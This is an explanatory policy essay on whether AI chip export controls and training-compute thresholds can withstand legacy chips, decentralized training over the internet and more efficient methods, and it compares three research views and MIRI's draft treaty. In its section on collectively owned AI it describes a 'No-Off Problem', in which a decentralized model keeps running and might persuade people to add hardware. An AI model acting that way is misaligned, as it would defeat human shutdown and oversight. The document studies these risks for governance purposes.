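# Could dangerous AI be trained on legacy chips and scattered consumer hardware?

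## What the chip controls cover and how training compute is counted

Developers train the most capable AI models by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialized chips, often tens of thousands at once, for weeks or months. Few companies can design these chips, and fewer can manufacture them. Since October 2022, the United States has used that scarcity to limit who can get the chips, mainly targeting China. US export law now covers the finished chips, the memory that sits beside the processor, and the machines factories need to produce both. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important makers of these machines outside the US, have their own rules, which partly match the American ones.

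The controls rest on the premise that a developer who cannot get the newest chips cannot train the most dangerous models. But enough older chips can do the same arithmetic, and researchers have trained models on machines, including gaming PCs, linked only by ordinary internet connections. Better methods also keep reducing the amount of arithmetic needed for a given ability. How far these developments undermine the premise depends mostly on the quantities involved.

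A dangerous model here means one that can seriously help someone build a mass-casualty weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or one that can act outside its operators' control. Several laws treat the amount of computation used in training as a rough proxy for these abilities, because a regulator can count it before anyone has tested the model.

### Process nodes and the two official lines

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Each node is named for a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number once matched a real dimension of the transistor but is now closer to a brand name. Each new generation still fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity per operation.

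US policy draws two lines through this sequence, and people often confuse them. The line at 28 nm comes from the rules attached to US chip factory subsidies, which limit what a subsidized company may build in China. The federal definition, in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, counts a logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) as legacy if it belongs to the 28 nm generation or an older one. The line at 16/14 nm comes from the export controls of October 2022. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, a study of Chinese chip production, classes logic chips at 28 nm and above as legacy and those at 16/14 nm and below as "leading edge", which fall under the export controls.

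The subsidy definition also never counts a chip as legacy if it has FinFET transistors, in which the current runs through a raised fin of silicon, or if it uses advanced 3D packaging. This excludes practically every chip anyone would now use for a large training run. Nvidia's V100, its main data center GPU of 2017, is a 12 nm FinFET chip, and its successor, the A100 of 2020, is on 7 nm. Nvidia's last 28 nm data center GPUs were chips like the M40 of 2015, which peaked at about 7 trillion operations a second. The H100, the standard data center chip of 2023, peaks at about 990 trillion, although in a less precise number format.

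People who worry about AI trained on "legacy chips" nearly always mean data center GPUs a generation or more behind, or Chinese chips made on 7 nm. These are older chips, but the legal definition of a legacy chip is narrower and covers none of them.

### Why the newest chips can be controlled at all

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength draws finer patterns. Rhodium Group explains that processors below 5 nm depend on EUV. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, and the fast memory that AI chips need comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A government that has the cooperation of these few firms, or of their home governments, can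 block much of the supply of advanced AI chips.

None of this is true of legacy chips. China had about 31 percent of world production at the end of 2023, up from 17 percent in 2015, and Rhodium Group cites a forecast of 39 percent of capacity by 2027. The US government can tax those chips or refuse to buy them, but it can't keep them from China.

Factories can use DUV machines to print finer features than the machines were designed for by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made 7 nm processors for Huawei this way. Because the same machines also make ordinary 28 nm chips, the 16/14 nm export limit is hard to enforce inside factories.

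### The layers of control

The controls furthest upstream cover chipmaking equipment. China cannot buy EUV machines, and the US restricts sales of other advanced tools to Chinese factories that produce at 16/14 nm or below. Huawei had used shell companies to obtain processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside chips, from TSMC. To prevent a repeat, the US introduced a "foundry due diligence" rule in early 2025 for foreign factories that make chips to order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US bans sales of 14nm and 16nm chips*, written shortly before the rule came out, a chip made at 16/14 nm or below with 30 billion or more transistors would be presumed restricted, and its designer would need a license to export it to China. A chip with fewer transistors would be exempt if a trusted company had packaged it. The V100, with 21 billion transistors, is below that threshold, and the H100, with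 80 billion, is above it.

In December 2024, the US also put export controls on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. AI chips need it because they do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. The think tank IFP noted two weaknesses in April 2025. The plan had leaked nearly six months early, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply. The control also applied only to memory sold separately, so a finished chip with the same memory already attached could still go to China if its processor was slow enough.

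The main measure for finished chips is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The basic limit is 4,800. An A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Process node is not part of the calculation.

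Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the limits. The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links, until the US closed that gap in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a much slower processor but plenty of fast memory. IFP estimated that it outperforms the H100 by 20 percent at inference, which means running a trained model. Inference performance also matters for training, because developers increasingly have models generate practice material and learn from their own attempts.

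A further rule bars exporters from supplying even slower chips, such as the H20, for a "supercomputer" in China. The think tank IFP calculated that roughly 2,700 H20s in one data center would reach the rule's performance threshold. Chinese firms had ordered about 1.3 million H20s at the time, so by IFP's calculation they would have needed around 500 separate data centers to stay legal. IFP thought this implausible because AI training benefits so much from being in one place. If training across many sites becomes practical, that inference gets weaker, and so does any limit applied to each site separately. A November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad already counts linked data centers together.

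### What stands in December 2026

US controls on selling finished chips to China have tightened and loosened. Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025 and, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, allowed them again three months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, went further in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export a class of chips to China or Macau. That class includes Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory.

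The easing has a TPP ceiling of 21,000, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 falls below it at about 15,800. Chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceed it; the B200 is at around 36,000. The easing also applies only to exports from the United States, after independent testing in an American laboratory. The presumption of denial remains for the same chips when they are shipped from a third country or transferred within China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China has to pass through the US, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff on it.

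Few of these chips have reached the mainland, and the main obstacle now is Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American hardware. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because China had not approved them, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

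The November rule also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that the chips would be sent on to China. It made an exception for US-headquartered buyers. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had never enforced. The repeal removed a control on exporting the trained parameters of AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

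Congress may soon tighten the chip controls further. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding several chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. None of the three had become law as of early December.

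### Two formulas

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets by having the model predict text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations, and so:

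**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives a training compute of 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or about 3.8e25 FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros), which matches the figure Meta reported.

The formula is an approximation. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so only that fraction counts. The formula also leaves out the text that a model generates for itself in later stages of training.

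On the supply side, a group of chips delivers:

**compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds**

FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can do each second. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful training work. It is never close to 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent, that many chips deliver about 6.5e18 FLOP/s and would need about 68 days for the whole training run. Meta's reported total of 30.84 million chip-hours equals 78 days on the same number of chips, which would put average utilization for the run nearer 35 percent.

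Each threat to the controls affects a different term in the compute calculation. Older chips have a lower peak speed, so the developer needs more of them or more time. Slow connections lower utilization, and better training methods reduce the total compute needed. To compare different kinds of hardware, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

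### Why training usually happens in one building

At full size, Meta's run processed about 16 million tokens per step, so it took roughly a million steps of around six seconds each. Within a step, groups of chips work on different text, each group with its own copy of the model. The groups must then pool their results so every copy makes the same adjustment before the next step. Each group's results contain one number per parameter, which comes to 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need 18 hours to send that once.

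A single copy of the model is too big for one chip. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, about a tenth of what the parameters alone take up, so each copy has to be split across many chips, which exchange partial results throughout each training step. Inside a server, Nvidia's links move up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip. Between servers, Meta gave each chip a connection of 50 gigabytes a second. Links this fast are affordable only over short distances, so the chips are housed in one building.

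But one site can draw only so much power, so the largest companies have begun to spread single training runs over several data centers joined by private fiber, which is called distributed training. In decentralized training, many independent owners train one model together over the ordinary internet. This depends on methods that send far less data, far less often.

### Three kinds of actor

An obstacle that stops one developer may barely affect another. A state can run factories at a loss for years and order its companies to buy their output. Rhodium Group estimated Chinese state support for chipmaking at more than $150 billion over a decade. Export controls can raise costs and cause delays for such a country, but they cannot stop it permanently.

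A company has to get its chips at an acceptable price and before its rivals do. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had money, but its chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by IFP. A company also has an address, a power supply and bank accounts, so its government can find it and give it orders. Whether export controls apply to a company depends on where it is and who owns it. An American firm that wants 20,000 H100s for a data center in Texas, for example, needs no export license.

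Loose groups of volunteers pool consumer GPUs (graphics cards sold for gaming) or a few rented servers. Most of their hardware is already in people's homes, where export licenses can't control it, and the group may have no single owner whom a law could hold responsible. But volunteers can go offline at any time, and their machines are connected by the same slow links as in the 18-hour example.

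## Three views on whether the controls still hold

Washington has not decided what it wants from the chip controls. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly. They think a middle path is more likely. The choice matters only if controlling chips still works, and researchers disagree about that. Some think the controls hold for the models that matter most. Others think the controls are failing and want governments to plan to manage without them. A third group thinks the controls work for now but will stop working unless governments extend them to amounts of hardware that a small company or a university department might own.

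People in this debate sometimes misunderstand one another because chip policy has two aims. Export controls deny hardware to particular countries. Compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer, help a government see who is training large models. A development can defeat one aim without affecting the other. If a Chinese company trains a model on 100,000 Chinese-made chips in one building, the export controls have failed, but satellites can still photograph the building. If an American startup trains a model across rented servers in ten countries, it may not break any export rule, but no regulator sees the whole run.

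### The controls hold where it matters

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the British research center GovAI, points out that governments can detect and count chips and keep them from particular buyers.

A developer who can't buy the newest chips can use older chips or scattered ones. Both slow training, and the slowdowns multiply because peak speed and utilization are both factors in the supply formula. Alexander Long, who works at the decentralized training company Pluralis Research, is optimistic about training over the internet, but his *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) still puts the slowdown from internet connections at about twofold for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. An H100's peak speed is about 3.2 times an A100's. At those rates, a developer would need about 3.2 × 2 × 16,384, or roughly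 100,000, A100s scattered across the internet to match the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

Meta's run is also more than two years old. Jaime Sevilla estimated in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a network that matched the leaders' compute today would have a fifth of theirs a year from now.

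Distance between computers causes delays that spending more can only partly reduce. Ege Erdil, also a researcher at Epoch AI, explained the problem in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Every connection on a route adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and longer routes have more connections. Light also travels through fiber-optic cable at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. These delays add to the limits on how much data the links can carry. Erdil concluded that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible.

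Training across several data centers is feasible but less efficient. Outsiders can't easily measure the loss. However, the largest companies still want giant single sites even though finding enough electricity for one is very hard, which suggests the loss is substantial.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, told Transformer that people overstate the risk of regulators losing track of developers if training across several sites becomes normal. Only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Firms that rent out computing power already record how much each customer uses, and by sharing those records they could spot a customer who had split one training run among several of them. Anyone building in secret would need sites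 too big to hide and would have to lay a lot of fiber between them.

This argument is about detecting training runs, and it works best for companies under the jurisdiction of the government doing the monitoring. Detection gives Washington no way to stop a Chinese developer whose government wants the run to succeed.

Sevilla is less sure than Erdil that slow links are the obstacle. After reviewing more than 100 papers, he concluded that bandwidth won't limit the size of internet training runs anytime soon, because developers have many ways to send less data and have barely begun to combine them. He expects hardware to be the limit instead. Decentralized projects would have to gather as many chips as the largest companies buy, which he thinks is unlikely this decade, even though their runs have been growing faster than frontier runs. The companies with the most chips have little reason to join,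 since they can afford data centers that do the same work more efficiently. Even a network of equal size would produce a somewhat weaker model, because the methods that save bandwidth reduce performance.

If Sevilla is right, the case for the controls rests on how many chips people are willing to pool. That number depends on prices and incentives, so unlike the speed of light, it can change.

Large companies can also copy whatever the small ones discover. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that methods for cutting communication change how a developer can use chips without reducing how many it needs, so whoever has the most chips keeps the lead. Fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, making them too expensive for most would-be rivals. The three researchers expect export controls to stay relevant for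 the foreseeable future.

The people who make this case also acknowledge its limits. Developers now do a growing share of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This needs fewer exchanges between chips than learning to predict text, so it suits scattered hardware better. Erdil told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand reinforcement learning well enough to say how much difference it would make.

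Sevilla expects decentralized projects to limit which models regulation can reach. A government that enforces its rules through large data centers can't enforce them on a model that people can train without one. He also expects such models not to fall very far behind the frontier, because methods and hardware keep improving for everyone. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can take them back. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with published models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

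Much therefore depends on what "where it matters" means. A fast-moving frontier protects whoever leads it if the danger is that a rival pulls ahead. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, a developer several years behind will still reach that level, however fast the frontier moves.

### The controls are giving way

Long wrote his essay to answer four common objections, one of which is that internet connections are too slow. He replied that people who say this are thinking of methods designed for data centers, where every chip exchanges data with many others. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results only to the next machine in line, which takes far less communication. He judged that connections a thousand times slower put a developer at about the same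 disadvantage as using chips one generation older.

He replies to the objection that home computers are too small by arguing that each one needs to hold only part of a model. One layer of Llama 3 70B, a large open-weight model released in 2024, takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

A third objection is price. Long thinks scattered machines could compete, because they need no cooling plant and their owners can put them wherever electricity is cheap. But he relies little on this argument. He thinks users choose the best model, so a method that produces a better one will win even if it is expensive.

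Long's boldest claim is that decentralized networks could become the largest computing pools in existence. He concedes that volunteers won't be enough. Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked in March 2020 at less than a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and its machines drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's planned 350,000 H100s would draw. Long argues that an AI network that paid people similarly could assemble hardware on the same scale.

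He made the comparison in watts because Bitcoin machines do no decimal arithmetic, which also means they can't train a model. Sevilla made it in dollars and got a much less impressive result. He valued Bitcoin's machines and sites at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data center. A data center of that size could still have handled a frontier training run at the end of 2025, so Long's idea also holds under Sevilla's comparison, provided that thousands of independent owners would spend as much on AI chips as others have spent on Bitcoin mining.

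Dean Ball, a policy writer, focuses more on the law. He published *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models above a compute threshold. Ball accepts thresholds as a first attempt, good enough to get the four or so largest companies talking to the government, but he doubts they can last. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small firms each year. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses small but capable models, because developers also learn to get more from less compute.

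Decentralized training makes rented computing harder to police. The Commerce Department had proposed that data centers verify the identity of foreign customers who train large models on rented machines, and Ball expected the requirement to apply only above a compute threshold. A customer who spreads the work over several facilities might not reach the threshold at any one of them. The November 2026 rule on rented chips partly addresses this problem by counting linked data centers together, but someone still has to discover the links.

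Ball also argues that nearly everyone in the field would gain if the technique improved. Large companies could pool sites when no single place has enough power. Startups could borrow spare capacity, and universities, most of which had a few hundred GPUs at best, could combine theirs. The export controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to improve it. Ball thinks progress is very likely when practically a whole research community wants to solve a problem.

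He is more cautious about how far distributed training will go. He thinks a network of millions of home computers is unlikely, and when he wrote, he didn't know whether data centers with different owners could share a training run. Startups have since trained mid-sized models on hardware from many contributors.

His deeper worry is that strict control would backfire. He compares it to the "War on Drugs", in which prohibition pushed the trade out of sight and left authorities with less influence over it. He wants governments to treat AI as a discovery about the world that they don't control by default, and to build institutions that can keep order once the technology is widespread.

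Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea that AI is a separate thing to govern. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) describes a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, digitized data and software. He argues that what people call AI is what this system can do once all four parts have improved enough. He extends the argument in *It's just distributed computing*, where "distributed computing" means this whole system of connected machines rather than training across several data centers.

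So a government can't govern AI without also governing chips, cloud companies, data, software and the internet. Mueller thinks plans to do this either won't work or would centralize power to an extraordinary degree, and he warns that they could backfire on the people who propose them. No state has authority over the whole system, and states compete with one another. He also argues that such plans would harm free expression, competition and people who want to try out new uses of computers. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces the fears behind the stricter proposals to three fallacies about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at every kind of mental work.

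Mueller's argument is strong against laws that try to cover every use of AI. It is weaker against the existing chip controls, because the best training chips are easy to distinguish from other hardware. They depend on high-bandwidth memory, which phones and ordinary PCs don't use. If serious training moves to gaming cards and older hardware, that distinction becomes harder to draw, and his dilemma applies to the chip controls too.

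### Would collectively owned AI be safer?

Long predicts that large companies and governments will lose control, and he argues that the result would be safer. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because Pluralis builds systems for decentralized training. His 2024 essay describes the goal as a "publicly owned" competitor to the few companies that dominate AI.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes how such a system would work. People contribute computing power to a training run and receive a proportional share of the finished model. Each machine holds only a piece of the model, so the machines answer requests together. Users need credentials, which the owners can sell. The design requires that people who don't trust one another can still train together, and that nobody can extract a usable copy of the whole model for less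 than it would cost to train one from scratch. If extraction were cheaper, a company could take the finished model, run it at lower cost in a data center and leave the contributors with worthless shares.

Long thinks this would reduce risk in several ways. Today a few companies decide how the most widely used models behave. His example is an AI tutor whose answers about history or politics would shape how millions of students see the world. With many owners, no single company would have that influence. The companies also take risks with safety because they fear a rival will get ahead. If pooled hardware produced the largest models, developers would gain more by joining than by racing. Smaller countries, which now use models designed under other governments' laws, could contribute hardware and get a say.

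The training data and methods would be public, so people could look for harmful behavior planted in the model. Nobody would hold a complete copy of the model, so nobody could remove its safeguards in private, as people can with an open-weight model.

However, Long considers what he calls the "No-Off Problem" the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal. A decentralized model can't be switched off like a company's servers, because it keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. Nearly all the participants would have to withdraw at about the same time to stop it, and they would lose money by doing so, while new people could join for the same profits. A model able to influence people might even persuade them to add more hardware.

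Long considers an emergency measure in which outsiders join a dangerous training run and spoil it with bad contributions. This would work only if the network checked contributions imperfectly. If it could easily verify all work, he thinks the only remaining option might be to physically disrupt the communication lines.

Kryś and colleagues agree that shared ownership could counter the concentration of power, and add that people might let a shared model learn from private data that never leaves their own machines. But they take no position on whether decentralized AI is good on balance, and they found no clear solution to the shutdown problem, which they consider worse than with open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it at scale still takes specialized chips, usually in a data center where a government can intervene. A network with no central operator may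 have no place where a government can do that.

Long's case for safety depends heavily on a system that did not exist when he described it. He left the technical details of locking up a model's parameters to later work and acknowledged that no system had combined all the properties that large-scale decentralized training needs. His argument about racing assumes a single dominant network, since two networks that both paid their owners for performance could compete as hard as companies do. The payments that attract people to the network would also discourage them from shutting it down. Openness and shared ownership would be real benefits, but Long doesn't show that they outweigh losing the ability to shut the network down.

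### The controls buy time and must widen

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accept much of the evidence that control is slipping, and conclude that governments should control far more. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would aim to cover the whole world. It would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

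| Activity | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training below 1e22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP | Allowed only with approved methods and the consent of US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training above 1e24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 1e23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
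| Groups of chips up to 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed outside monitored facilities |
| Groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must register them and keep them in monitored facilities |

These limits are low. Meta used 38 times the banned amount of computing power to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. DeepSeek used about three times the banned amount for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier when the treaty was written. The treaty sets the limits below the level expected to be dangerous because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limits are also meant to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Once one did, governments would have to control who ran it as well as who trained new ones, which would take much more intrusive rules.

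The hardware limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assumed that these chips would run at 50 percent utilization in a fast 8-bit number format, reaching 1e22 FLOP in about a week and 1e24 FLOP in two years. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore do a small training run easily, but a banned one would be impractically slow.

Better methods erode that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which would shrink the largest group of chips a government can safely ignore at the same rate. If 16 H100s were a safe limit at the start, the limit would be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the researchers think monitoring those would be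 wrong even if it were possible. They would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Waiting also allows chips to spread. Scher and colleagues focus on the number of unmonitored chips, so governments would have to find those already sold as well as track new ones. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sees the same deadline from an engineering perspective, because governments can build monitoring into chips only while a few firms make nearly all of them, and that period is ending. Ansari cites estimates that tamper-resistant meters for counting a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

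On this view, scattered training is a reason to widen the rules rather than give up on them. In another MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends limits on the memory as well as the computing power of a group of chips, together with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. The draft treaty already has a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. It also treats chips as one group if they work on the same task over a network, wherever they are. Under that definition, a volunteer network with more than 16 H100-equivalents would be illegal unless its members moved their machines into monitored facilities.

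Today's export controls try to keep China behind the United States, whereas the treaty would require both countries to stop. Its members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues see little use in one country stopping alone, because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

### How far the treaty reaches into ordinary computing

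The main objection to the treaty is that it would bring much ordinary computing under government control. Half a million dollars' worth of chips is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a university, a hospital or a startup. The memory limit covers even more computing, because the draft counts graphics cards as AI chips. Fifty-four gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building, whatever their owner used them for.

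Members would also need permission to sell "advanced computer chips" to anyone outside the treaty. The draft defines these as all chips made at 28 nm or on a newer process node, whereas US subsidy law uses 28 nm to identify the older chips that matter less. The treaty's definition would cover the processors in phones, laptops and many cars.

Scher and colleagues reply that very few individuals own 16 H100s and that nobody would exceed that threshold by accident with a few old game consoles. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. They concede the larger worry, that a government could abuse its power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because a handful of people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also point to existing inspections of nuclear facilities and limits on publishing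 nuclear research.

These replies will persuade people who already think that superintelligence is close and likely to be catastrophic. The ban's proponents say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the costs. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who agrees with Mueller that the fear rests on fallacies, would see mostly the costs. GovAI's researchers, who support some control of computing power, call it a "double-edged sword" that governments can also use to restrict civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. Ball's warning about prohibition also applies, since a ban this broad would give many more people a reason to hide their work.

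The treaty has no political support yet, as its authors acknowledge. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence between governments, such as greater openness about AI projects, and adding the stricter rules later.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement is partly about values, above all about how much freedom and privacy it is worth giving up to reduce a risk of unknown size. But much of it comes down to questions of fact:

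- How much computing power does it take to train a dangerous model? The draft treaty assumes that 1e24 FLOP is already close enough to danger to justify a ban. If the real amount is a hundred times higher, scattered projects have much further to go.
- How fast do better methods lower that amount? A threefold drop each year would soon make any fixed limit useless. A slower decline, or one that helps mainly the largest developers, would give the controls a longer life.
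- What does the same training cost on older chips? A multiple of the normal price could ruin a company and still be acceptable to a state.
- How much does training lose over ordinary internet connections? Long put the slowdown at about twofold for a small model, while Erdil thought a frontier model almost impossible to train that way.
- What have people already trained over the internet? Sevilla expects these runs to stay behind the frontier this decade, but they have been growing faster than frontier runs.
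- What could gaming cards contribute? Long counts on consumer hardware, and Ball doubts that a network of home computers will ever train a leading model.
- How many controlled chips get through? A developer who can buy, rent or smuggle enough new chips has no need for old or scattered ones.
- Would anyone notice scattered training? Heim and Pilz expect a short list of companies to watch, whereas MIRI's researchers want to track much smaller groups of chips because they fear that a short list would miss some of the danger.

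## How much computing power a dangerous model takes to train

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 1e24 FLOP. Most thresholds in existing government rules are ten to a hundred times higher. Training a dangerous model in three months would take a few hundred H100s if danger begins near the treaty's threshold, or tens of thousands if it begins near the highest government threshold.

### The lines in law

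Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which gives the official reasoning for the threshold, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Lawmakers wanted to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP to train. The EU also counts the compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and for generating synthetic training data. Officials are supposed to adjust the threshold as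 methods and hardware improve. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class if it finds the model equally capable.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds of 1e26 FLOP for models in general and 1e23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Developers above either threshold had to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety tests. The order gave no calculation for either number and treated both as placeholders until the Commerce Department replaced them. No publicly known model had reached the general threshold at the time, so it was aimed at the next generation. The lower threshold reflected a fear that biology models could be dangerous with much less training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

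California's SB 53, signed that September, kept the 1e26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state agency will review each year whether the definition still makes sense.

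Lawmakers set these thresholds near the computing power used to train the most advanced models at the time, or near what they expected later models to need. They did not base them on observations of a model becoming dangerous at a particular size. For scale, one H100 at 40 percent utilization delivers about 3.1e21 FLOP in 90 days.

| Training compute | Where the line appears | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
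|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP | Revoked US order, for biological sequence data | About 32 |
| 1e24 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | About 325 |
| 1e25 FLOP | EU AI Act | About 3,250 |
| 1e26 FLOP | Revoked US order and California's SB 53 | About 32,500 |

### What recent models used

Most developers of closed models keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 1e25 FLOP. Where it could, it multiplied parameters by tokens, or chips by time. For other models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 5e25 FLOP could easily have used 2e25 or 1e26.

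Training compute is easier to estimate for the main Chinese open-weight models, because their developers publish more. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, which comes to about 3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for V4 Pro, its flagship of April 2026. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 4.9e10 × 3.2e13, or 9.4e24 FLOP. About two trillion more tokens, or a modest amount of later training, would put V4 Pro over the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

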